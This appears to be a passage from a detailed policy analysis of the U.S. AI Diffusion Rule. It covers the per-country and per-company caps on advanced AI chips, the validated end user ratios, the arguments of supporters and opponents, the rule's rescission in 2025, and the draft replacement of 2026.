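Part of the objection is that an equal cap constrains the few countries that want large data centers and doesn't affect the rest, such as Tuvalu. CSIS reported that India had about 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity planned, and that Reliance Industries had announced a 3-gigawatt campus in Jamnagar that it expected to fill with Blackwell chips. Malaysia was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia hardware. One country's allocation would have filled about 3 percent of that portion.

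Carnegie Endowment's May article supported the basic structure of the rule but recommended a higher cap for India, with a further increase available in return for a government agreement. According to the article, 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, since most data centers contain far fewer chips, but India would likely reach the cap quickly.

Defenders could also reply that the allocation was only one of several routes to chips. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from a policy research center in Bangalore, explained that Indian companies could apply for validated status and receive chips outside the national total. American cloud companies with that status could also build in India without using the allocation. CSIS thought this gave India some protection, because its AI infrastructure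 was more closely tied to the large American cloud companies than Malaysia's. But this route made India dependent on Washington, since the U.S. government had to grant an Indian company the status first.

An equal cap for each country is easier to defend if the aim was to stop large training clusters from appearing outside the favored countries. A cluster of 200,000 chips can train the same model in Tuvalu as in India, so the country's population doesn't matter. But by that reasoning, BIS should have capped the size of each cluster. Twenty Indian hospitals and banks with 2,500 H100s each would have used up the national allocation without anyone building a large cluster.

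An equal cap for each country made less sense if the aim was to limit how many chips could leak to China. About 150 allocations add up to some 7.5 million H100s, far more than smugglers would need, and a country's total is a poor measure of how carefully its buyers guard their chips. The license reviews would have limited leaks more than the caps, because they would have let BIS examine each buyer.

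The Carnegie Endowment's January article defended the cap more broadly, arguing that it would matter only to the few countries able to build major AI data centers and that most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis, put over half of AI data-center capacity in the United States and more than three-quarters in the favored group. But CSIS rejected the conclusion that the cap would matter little. It argued that governments that had planned their economies around data centers would resent being forbidden to compete, even if they were unlikely to win.

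Later figures slightly weaken the case for the caps. In 2026 the American think tank IFP estimated that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power was in the United States. IFP and SemiAnalysis may not have measured the same thing, but there is no sign that computing power moved abroad quickly after the caps ended.

### First come, first served

The rule set a total for each country but had no method for dividing it among buyers. CSIS and Takshashila described the allocation as first come, first served. BIS would have approved orders until the TPP ran out, without considering whether a later buyer had a better use for the chips. The host government had no say either. An investor could have built a data center in Malaysia to rent chips to customers in Europe and used up most of what Malaysian companies could license until 2028.

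Such a system rewards buyers who order early. To limit hoarding, BIS would generally license no more chips than the purchase order listed, and licenses would normally last one year instead of the usual four. Neither safeguard was very strong, because the purchase order could be contingent on license approval. A company could sign a conditional contract for 20,000 H100s, take up two-fifths of the allocation, and decide afterwards whether it had the money. The dashboard might have made a rush worse in the last few months, since every competitor could see how little was left.

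CSIS expected governments to respond by steering the chips toward national priorities before private firms could claim them, and thought neighboring countries might pool their allocations. Either approach could have worked, but a government would have needed its own way to control orders, because BIS dealt only with the exporter.

In the rule's favor, the buyers that people would most want to protect mostly did not have to wait for a license. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations, were small enough to need no license. The largest companies could avoid the wait by becoming validated end users. Mid-sized buyers, and large ones whose status BIS had not yet approved, still had to wait. CSIS saw a real problem for the large buyers awaiting approval, because developers often build data centers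 with borrowed money and must make their payments whether or not the chips arrive. Takshashila, by contrast, considered the licenses well suited to urgent projects.

BIS could have reserved part of each allocation for later years or limited the share that one buyer could take. Either measure would have required more rules and decisions from an agency that wanted fewer case-by-case negotiations.

### Ten members of the European Union in, seventeen out

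The favored group included ten of the 27 European Union members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other seventeen, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the Baltic states, each had a cap.

This conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods move between members without customs checks. A company in Berlin would have needed permission to send a server of H100s to its own office in Warsaw, because U.S. rules treated the transfer as a reexport. A Polish company with a data center in Germany could not have used the exception for favored countries, because its headquarters were in Poland, though it could have expected approval if it applied for a license. On the Lawfare podcast, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security noted the European Commission's complaint that the rule was breaking up the single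 market.

The choice was also hard to explain by alliances. CSIS found the absence of Poland and the Baltic states striking, given their vigorous support for U.S. security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It inferred that a country's export controls and enforcement also had to match those of the United States closely enough to prevent diversion. Heim and Egan gave much the same explanation, though Heim said he could not say how officials had chosen the middle group.

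That test makes sense for chips, because a friendly government that cannot track reexports may lose more of them than a neutral government that can. But the Carnegie Endowment's May article judged the risk of smuggling from the excluded EU members to be low, and recommended adding the whole EU to the favored group, along with Israel, Switzerland and Iceland. The single market strengthens this recommendation. A smuggler can drive a server between Warsaw and Berlin without passing customs, so a rule that treats Poland and Germany differently depends almost entirely on companies' willingness to obey it.

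The harm to Poland or Portugal would probably have been small at first. Neither was among the countries CSIS expected to lose most, and validated American or French companies could have built there without using the national allocation. The rule would mainly have restricted local companies that wanted to own large clusters. Egan praised BIS for publishing its reasoning in a field where governments usually decide in private. Yet the rule offered Poland no way out of the middle group. It described how a government could double its allocation, but a Carnegie Endowment analysis complained that it did not mention joining the favored countries.

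## A cap for each company: validated end users in the AI Diffusion Rule

Companies in Poland, Malaysia and the rest of the middle group could apply to become validated end users (VEUs) instead of depending on their country's allocation. BIS approves VEUs in advance, so exporters can ship to them without a license for each order. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed VEUs many more chips than ordinary buyers, but it capped each company at either a share of the computing power it owned or a fixed amount in each country.

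### The Data Center VEU program of October 2024

Until 2024 the VEU program covered only China and India. Its members included Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin and the Chinese subsidiary of the American chip maker AMD. BIS opened the program to data centers on October 2, 2024, in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Data centers could get the new Data Center VEU status in any country where AI chips then needed a license, except countries under an arms embargo. The eligible countries included the Gulf states and Vietnam but not Malaysia.

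A data center in Saudi Arabia, for example, would have become a VEU like this:

1. The company applies, describing the site, its guards and cybersecurity, its suppliers, its current and potential customers, and how much computing power each use requires.
2. The Saudi government gives the Commerce and State Departments assurances that the technology will be safe there.
3. A committee of U.S. agencies reviews the application and may ask to inspect the site.
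4. If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, and adds the company to a public list. Exporters can then ship to the site without individual licenses.
5. Twice a year the company reports its stock of chips, how it is using them, who its customers are and what those customers do with the computing power.

The program had no numerical cap. BIS planned to set conditions for each data center based on its risk, and one of its examples was a promise not to supply computing power above certain thresholds to countries of concern. A company would still have had to bargain with the U.S. government, as G42 did for its license, but once rather than for every shipment. BIS expected about ten applications, so it probably had a few large projects in mind. BIS abolished the program in 2026.

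### Universal status and the three ratios

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split Data Center VEU status into a universal and a national version. BIS made both available as soon as it published the rule, months before the May compliance date. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) announced the codes that exporters would enter on their shipping records.

Universal status was open to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or one of its 18 partners. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Under the text in AGORA, BIS had 30 days to decide on a complete application. Once approved, the company had to tell BIS about each new site 180 days before the first chips arrived.

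Three ratios limited where such a company could put its chips:

- It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored group of countries.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.
- If it was an American company, it could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The rule measured a company's AI computing power as the combined TPP of all 3A090.a chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count. Chips that the company rented from others did not count either, although their owner needed its own authorization to receive them.

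Under the 7 percent limit, a company would have had to build in at least four middle-group countries to use its full 25 percent, because three would have allowed only 21 percent. Only American companies would have had to keep half of their computing power at home. A French cloud company would have had to keep three-quarters in the favored group, but it could have put all of that in Sweden and none in France.

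### National status and the quarterly allocation

National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Each approval covered one country, so a company that wanted to build in both Malaysia and Indonesia needed two. The company received a fixed allocation in each country, which rose over time. The first two columns of the table below come from the rule.

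| Period | Allocation per company per country (TPP) | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | about 17,600 |
| April–June 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | about 26,400 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | about 35,200 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | about 44,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | about 52,800 |
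| April–June 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | about 74,700 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | about 96,700 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | about 118,700 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | about 140,700 |

These are running totals. A company that had 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter, not 60,000.

As with the country allocation, BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s, since every TPP figure in the table is an exact multiple of 15,825. It added 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and 50,000 at each step after that.

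BIS said it had studied the size and growth of the clusters needed to train the biggest models, then set the allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it thought the most advanced models would require. The table therefore implies a rough forecast of frontier cluster sizes. If 120,000 H100s would be a year behind in early 2026, BIS must have thought a frontier cluster needed about that many in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected a frontier cluster to need about 320,000 in early 2026. If frontier clusters grew faster than that, validated companies would fall further behind than BIS intended, unless it revised the table.

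BIS based the caps on the size of single clusters but applied them to all the chips a company owned in a country. A company with ten data centers of 32,000 H100s each would have used up its 2027 allocation without having any cluster near the frontier.

### Small orders

A buyer who needed a modest number of chips could use a new license exception called Low Processing Performance. It allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, 750 B200s, or 500 B300s. BIS considered this well below what training the most advanced models requires. The exception was available everywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and companies headquartered in those places could not use it anywhere.

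The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the yearly limit, counting purchases from all sellers. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and had to notify BIS before any shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The exporter had to sell directly to the final owner, without distributors.

The rule defined the recipient as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so subsidiaries shared one limit and a company could not exceed it by ordering through several of them. A smuggler could still have tried to set up several companies with different owners on paper, and exporters would have had only each buyer's statement and their own checks to detect this. But BIS would have received the certificates and could have looked for suspicious patterns.

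Thirty buyers who each used the full exception for one year would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than their country's three-year allocation. None of these chips counted toward the allocation, so it covered only part of what a country could receive.

### Company ABC and the country total

BIS used a hypothetical company, ABC, to explain how the company and country limits worked together. Before ABC has VEU status, its licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. Once it becomes a national VEU, it no longer needs licenses, and its new chips count only against its own allocation.

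Suppose ABC is in Malaysia and receives 10,000 H100s under ordinary licenses in early 2025. These use 158 million of Malaysia's 790 million TPP. In July, BIS makes ABC a national VEU, which allows it to have up to 80,000 H100s in the country. That limit includes the chips ABC has already installed, so it can add 70,000. The rule had no procedure for returning the 158 million TPP to Malaysia's allocation, so the first 10,000 chips would apparently have counted against both Malaysia's limit and ABC's.

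BIS allowed several national VEUs in one country, each with a full allocation. Five of them could together have had 1.6 million H100s in Malaysia by 2027, 32 times the country allocation. BIS could have prevented this by rejecting applications, but no numerical limit in the rule would have. The 790 million TPP cap therefore limited purchases by a country's unvalidated buyers more than it limited the country's total.

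BIS intended the two limits to work together. It wrote that the country allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for VEU status. A tight national total was part of that incentive, because a company that expected it to run out had good reason to accept inspections and security rules.

### How much one cloud company could put in Malaysia

Take an American cloud company that owns AI chips equal to 1 million H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP. The fleet is imaginary, with a size chosen for easy arithmetic. With universal status, the company would have these limits:

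| Where the chips are | Maximum share | H100-equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 7% | 70,000 | 1.106 billion |
| All middle-group countries together | 25% | 250,000 | 3.95 billion |
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 | 7.9 billion |

The company could therefore place 40 percent more computing power in Malaysia than the whole country allocation provided for everyone else.

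The 70,000 assumes that the chips in Malaysia are part of the original million. If the company leaves all its existing chips where they are and buys new ones for Malaysia, the purchase also increases its total. Writing *x* for the new chips and *H* for those elsewhere, the limit becomes:

*x* ≤ 0.07 × (*H* + *x*), so *x* ≤ 0.0753 × *H*

With 1 million H100s elsewhere, the company could add about 75,000 in Malaysia. Beyond that limit, it would have to add about 13 H100s in other countries for each additional one in Malaysia.

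The other two ratios determined where much of that growth had to happen. If the company had reached both the 25 percent and 50 percent limits and wanted another 1,000 H100s in the middle group, it would have had to add at least 3,000 in the favored countries, including at least 2,000 in the United States.

The 7 percent limit allowed smaller companies far fewer chips in any one country. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have put 7,000 in Malaysia. One with 24,000 could have put about 1,700 there, roughly what any eligible buyer could get each year under the small-order exception. A national VEU, by contrast, could have had 80,000 H100s in Malaysia from July 2025, however few it owned elsewhere. A universal VEU would have needed about 4.6 million H100s in total for its 7 percent to equal the 320,000 allowed to a national VEU in 2027. The rule did not reserve national status for companies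 from the middle group, so a mid-sized American or European cloud company might have done better to apply for that status.

The rule was less clear about companies whose total shrank. If the company with 1 million H100s had 70,000 in Malaysia, its 7 percent limit, and scrapped 100,000 old ones in Texas, the limit would fall to 63,000. It would then be 7,000 over in Malaysia without having shipped anything there. The rule banned companies from "transferring or installing" chips above the limit, which might cover only new chips. It set February 1 and August 1 as the dates for measuring the 50 percent limit each year, but did not clearly set dates for the other two limits. A company near a limit would also have had a reason to keep old chips in the United States rather than scrap them, since an old A100 still counted at its full 4,992 TPP.

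### What a company had to do to qualify

Both kinds of VEU had to meet many conditions. Their data centers had to satisfy FedRAMP High, the standard the U.S. government sets for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rule banned windows in the areas that held the servers and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Companies also needed plans to prevent anyone from seizing the chips and ways to detect tampering.

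Some of the most important requirements did not apply immediately. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) pointed out that companies had until January 2026 to meet security requirements including FedRAMP High, the cybersecurity rules for AI and the vetting of staff. A national VEU could therefore have received up to 100,000 H100s in 2025 on a promise to meet those standards later. The delay was probably unavoidable if BIS wanted companies to join soon, because a data center can't meet a standard like FedRAMP High quickly, but it meant that companies could add chips faster than they improved security.

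Staff with unescorted access had to be vetted. The rule excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and called for extra checks on anyone who had worked for a company headquartered in one.

Under the ownership rules, a VEU had to report shares or debt held by companies or governments from arms-embargoed countries. The only exception was for stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies that traded mainly on a stock exchange in a favored country. The exception was narrow because $1 million is far less than 1 percent of a large listed company. BIS could also examine whether foreign owners had influence over the VEU, using criteria the government applies to contractors that handle classified information.

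A VEU also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It had to stop relying on any equipment on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks, which includes products from Huawei and ZTE. A data center therefore could not plan to run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. This condition protected Nvidia's chips from theft and reduced the market for Chinese suppliers in third countries.

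The conditions also limited what a company could do with its chips. A VEU needed permission to train the most advanced closed models, broadly those that took at least 10^26 operations, in a middle-group country. It also needed permission to rent computing power for such training to a company from outside the favored group. It could run finished models for customers wherever the other conditions allowed. The caps were a useful backup to the training restriction because officials can count the chips in a building more easily than they can find out what those chips are computing. If every company had obeyed the restriction, the caps would have added little protection against frontier training in the middle group.

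BIS required companies to account for the chips at each facility twice a year, including any they had lost, moved or sold. The October 2024 program had required every data center to report how it used its computing power and what its customers did with theirs. The January rule dropped both requirements, and only national VEUs still had to list their customers. BIS would have learned more about the customers of a Malaysian data center than about those of a much larger American-owned one nearby. Universal VEUs were still responsible for preventing prohibited uses, including use by Chinese military and intelligence bodies.

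National VEUs also had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A long delay could mean that a chip was no longer where its owner claimed.

A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide. For a cloud company with data centers in many countries, that threat was much more serious than being refused a single license. CSIS interpreted the rule's caps as an admission that the United States could not police every data center. VEU status partly avoided that problem by leaving much of the checking to the companies and their outside assessors, and by giving the companies a strong reason to comply.

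### Who gains from a ratio

A company at its limit abroad could grow there only if it also grew at home.

BIS presented the ratio as a way to combine American growth with security. BIS had concluded that American AI developers might need to build large clusters and store their models abroad, the latter to serve foreign customers well. The ratio lets a company keep expanding abroad while most of its computing power stays in countries that BIS trusts, whereas a fixed cap would have restricted the company more as it grew. Unlike the country allocation, the amount of computing power allowed under the ratio also increases as chips improve. When a company replaces its H100s with B200s, the TPP it may place in Malaysia rises along with its total.

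Rhodium Group saw the rule as part of a broader strategy to keep the United States at the center of frontier training, by making the largest American cloud companies keep at least half their computing power at home, and to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure. A supporter could call that dependence a benefit, because the U.S. government can more easily inspect and influence data centers run by American companies.

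A government in the middle group could reasonably see the same policy as protection for companies that were already large. A company with ten times as many chips as a competitor could put ten times as many in Malaysia, even if both guarded them equally well. The number of chips a company has in the United States is a poor guide to the risk of theft in Malaysia. The ratio also made foreign projects depend on American ones. If a shortage of electricity delayed a company's campus in Virginia, it might have had to postpone its campus in Malaysia, where power was available.

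In any one country, a national VEU's allocation would soon have been larger than 7 percent of most companies' fleets, so the claim that the rule favored American clouds over local companies is only partly right about quantities. The advantages of universal status were mainly procedural, as the table shows.

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered by one approval | All except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | One |
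| Time limit for a decision | 30 days, "as appropriate" | None stated |
| Extra conditions for approval | None beyond the published list | Possible, depending on the country |
| Customer lists | Not required | With the application and twice a year |
| Agreement with the host government | Not required for approval | Unclear |

The last row could have mattered most to a local company. Under one part of the rule, the United States might seek assurances from the host government before granting national status. Another part made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Under the stricter reading, a Malaysian company with excellent security could not have qualified until its government reached an arrangement with the United States, while an American company could have built in Malaysia without waiting for one. If a country's existing arrangement ended, however, BIS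 could have withdrawn the American company's permission to operate there.

A local company would also have found it harder to meet the conditions. Large American clouds already sold services to federal agencies and knew the FedRAMP process, while a new company in Kuala Lumpur would have had to learn it and find an accredited assessor. These requirements are reasonable for a site with 100,000 advanced chips, but they add a fixed cost that a large company can spread over many data centers. American companies' advantage under the rule would have depended mainly on how quickly BIS approved national VEUs and how many governments were willing to make arrangements with the U.S. government.

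## How the worldwide caps were opposed, withdrawn and not replaced

Opposition to the caps began before BIS published them. On January 5, 2025, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the American software and cloud company Oracle, wrote on the company's blog that the planned rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and push much of the world toward Chinese technology. Nvidia and Microsoft also came out against the rule. But other AI companies publicly supported it, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq. One was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed a public comment asking BIS to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

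Each company's position suited its business. Nvidia sells the chips, and Oracle and Microsoft rent them out in countries whose chip imports the rule would have capped. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers who want the same hardware.

### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" on the day BIS released it, and argued that it would weaken American leadership without making the country safer. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, later described Nvidia as the most notable critic among AI companies. Oracle also had a lot to lose, because in October 2024 it had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in cloud data centers in Malaysia. As a universal VEU, it could have placed at most 7 percent of its AI computing power there.

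The caps would probably have cost Nvidia few sales in 2025, because other buyers wanted the chips. Early that year, Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips about as fast as its suppliers could make them, so a server that could not go to Malaysia would probably have gone to Texas. The caps were a bigger threat to Oracle, which had customers to serve in Malaysia, and they could have reduced Nvidia's sales too once supply caught up with demand.

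Opponents put more weight on the argument that the caps would help China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing in May 2025 that the plan "would have handed over key markets to China", as MeriTalk reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made the case at more length in February. He predicted that governments in the middle group would look elsewhere if they could not count on enough American chips, and he compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks. A country that builds its data centers around Huawei's chips also trains its engineers on Huawei's software, and it may not switch back when the United States loosens its limits.

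Heim and other supporters of the rule answered that China had few chips to sell. Some of the best evidence for this came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, who had helped to end the rule. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Even if each had matched an H100, the whole year's output would have equaled only four country allocations. A country that reached its cap in 2025 could not have replaced Nvidia with Huawei on a large scale.

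Kessler's figure covers one year, but Smith was worried about the next decade. If Chinese factories could export in volume by 2028, a cap that looked harmless in 2025 might have created customers for them. BIS could have raised the allocations before then, but it had declined to publish figures beyond 2027, so a government planning a data center for the 2030s could not be sure that BIS would raise them.

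### Smuggling and the location of frontier training

Supporters thought the rule would close routes through third countries. In its comment, Anthropic described smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. It also asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders that could go to the middle group of countries without a license, about 1,700 H100s a year, because a smuggler could stay below it. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the smuggling stories as "tall tales" and said American firms should focus on innovation.

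Later events support Anthropic's claim that such routes exist, though they don't settle the claim about lobsters. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that his agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The indictment is only an accusation, but the size of the alleged scheme makes it hard to argue that AI servers are too large and heavy to smuggle in quantity. It is less clear that a cap would have helped, since it would have stopped smugglers only once their country's allocation had run out.

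The other main argument for the rule was that the largest training clusters should stay in places the United States trusts. Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) quotes a letter in which senators warned that companies were "eager" to move much of their AI infrastructure abroad in return for generous subsidies. The senators wanted to keep security requirements for overseas data centers as a "backstop". Reuters' *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had urged Kessler, then awaiting confirmation, to strengthen the January chip rules because of DeepSeek.

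Microsoft's reply is the most useful because Smith conceded so much in it. He asked the new administration to keep security standards for data centers abroad and drop the limits on quantity. He could reasonably ask what a cap adds once a site in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi has passed every inspection.

A defender of caps would say that they address the risk posed by the host government, whereas inspections address theft and misuse by outsiders. A government can change its alliances after the chips arrive or seize a secure data center, and the United States cannot easily take back 300,000 chips. How much protection a cap adds therefore depends mostly on how far one trusts the host government. The extra protection seems small for Poland, but it matters more for a government that also has close ties to China.

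### Offense to allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the diplomatic objection itself when it withdrew the rule, writing in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status". The European Commission had protested the day the rule was released that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a lawyer who was otherwise uneasy about the withdrawal conceded that the rule had left out many friendly countries, including Iceland, Israel and much of Eastern Europe.

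Supporters had less to say in reply to this objection, apart from Heim's and Egan's point that friendship with the United States does not guarantee good export controls. But BIS could have met the objection without giving up caps altogether, either by moving countries into the favored group, as the Carnegie Endowment recommended, or by offering more to countries that cooperated. Anthropic suggested letting middle-group countries with strong data-center security obtain more chips through agreements with the U.S. government.

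### Paperwork and predictability

In the same announcement, BIS wrote that the rule would have "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements". This criticism had some merit, because exporters would have had to deal with three groups of countries, two kinds of VEU, several license exceptions and a running total for each country. Most sales of data-center chips to Malaysia or Switzerland had previously needed no license.

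Supporters answered that published caps let buyers plan. A company in Malaysia could have looked up how much of the national allocation remained before it bought land, and a VEU would have known its limit for each quarter through 2027. Heim preferred published caps to negotiating every large deal in private, as the government had done with G42.

In June 2025, a month after the rule was withdrawn and with no replacement in place, industry officials were calling the state of the controls "incredibly unclear", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had asked BIS to publish answers to common questions. At about the same time, a BIS official acknowledged that license applications were taking longer than usual, according to Export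 Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025).

In July, House Republicans led by Mark Alford of Missouri pressed the Commerce Department to replace the caps quickly. *Republicans urge Commerce to finalize AI policy* (Mueller, 2025) reported that they wanted a less burdensome policy that would give American companies "a stable environment to compete and win". Neither they nor the chip companies wanted the caps back, but they had found that an unwritten policy was also a burden, which had been part of the supporters' case for publishing a rule.

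### The withdrawal of May 2025

Cruz announced at the May hearing that President Trump had confirmed the plan to rescind the rule, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*. BIS officially announced the rescission on May 13, two days before the compliance deadline for most of the rule's requirements. Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement "in the future".

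BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, another covered the use of American chips to train and run Chinese AI models, and the third described ways to keep chips from being diverted. None of them limited the quantity of chips a country or company could receive.

The lawyer writing on Mondaq compared withdrawing the rule before replacing it to throwing out a worn toaster before buying a new one. The worry was mainly about rented computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights of the most advanced models and presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorized export of such weights. That gave BIS an indirect way to restrict rentals, and the withdrawal removed it. BIS did not limit rentals directly until November 2026. Under the guidance, an exporter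 might still need a license if it knew that its chips would train models for certain military or weapons uses, but a cloud provider often cannot see the purpose of the training.

### A rule still in effect that BIS did not enforce

Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, including its caps, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. In the web version of its announcement, BIS wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one.

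Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress a limited time to reject them using fast procedures. The Commerce Department argued that all it had done was begin the process of rescinding the caps rule and tell the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

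In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it considered the policy of not enforcing the caps final, because BIS had applied it to every company at once and had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. The policy therefore counted as a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. GAO's decision did not bring the caps back, and BIS was still following the policy when it issued new guidance at the end of May.

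That guidance, dated May 31, 2026, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied, ending doubts about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it was declining to enforce only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added. As a result, a license requirement for the most powerful chips formally covered every country, but BIS enforced it only for some buyers. The table shows how the requirement then applied to five buyers of H100s.

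| Buyer | License requirement in the regulations? | Did BIS enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Shanghai | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi-owned company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | Yes | Yes, because of its parent |
| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | No |
| German-owned company in Germany | Yes, but with an exception | No |

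An exporter who shipped H100s to the Malaysian-owned company without a license was relying entirely on BIS's promise.

It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of confusion. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), summarizing a Reuters story, described the guidance as closing a potential loophole, but BIS presented it as clarifying a requirement that had applied since November 2023. If BIS was right, any unlicensed sales to those subsidiaries since then had been violations. BIS seems to have considered this possibility, because it reminded companies how to report their own violations.

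But BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had. At a House hearing in July, Republican Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about this passage. According to Legis1, it appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. The allowance meant that data centers did not have to shut down over an ambiguity BIS had created, but it also let companies that had exploited the ambiguity keep benefiting from it.

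The withdrawal may also have weakened the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 after Huawei used an intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Under this rule, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls unless the foundry has carried out certain checks. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren explained that the rule did not itself require a license but relied on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. As a result, a foundry that shipped chips to an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia might face no license requirement that BIS was enforcing.

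The concern was bipartisan. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to state clearly that the foundry rule was still in effect (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Warren's letter also cites a small sign that BIS had considered the matter. In June, BIS uploaded a set of questions and answers that did not address the problem, but the file name contained "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule. BIS later changed the name.

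### The 2026 draft: a license for almost every sale

By then, BIS had already submitted the promised replacement rule for review and withdrawn it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July 2025 that the administration was still working on a replacement. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to the official description quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and provide a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology.

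The department did not publish the text. What outsiders know of it comes from reporters who saw it or spoke to people who had. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in early March that companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. The requirements would have grown with the size of the purchase:

- News reports put the first step at about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Purchases below that would get a simpler review, and buyers of more would need authorization in advance, before the exporter applied for a license.
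- For 200,000 chips or more, the draft considered making approval depend on investment by the foreign country in American data centers, or on security guarantees. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, took this from a document that Reuters had seen.

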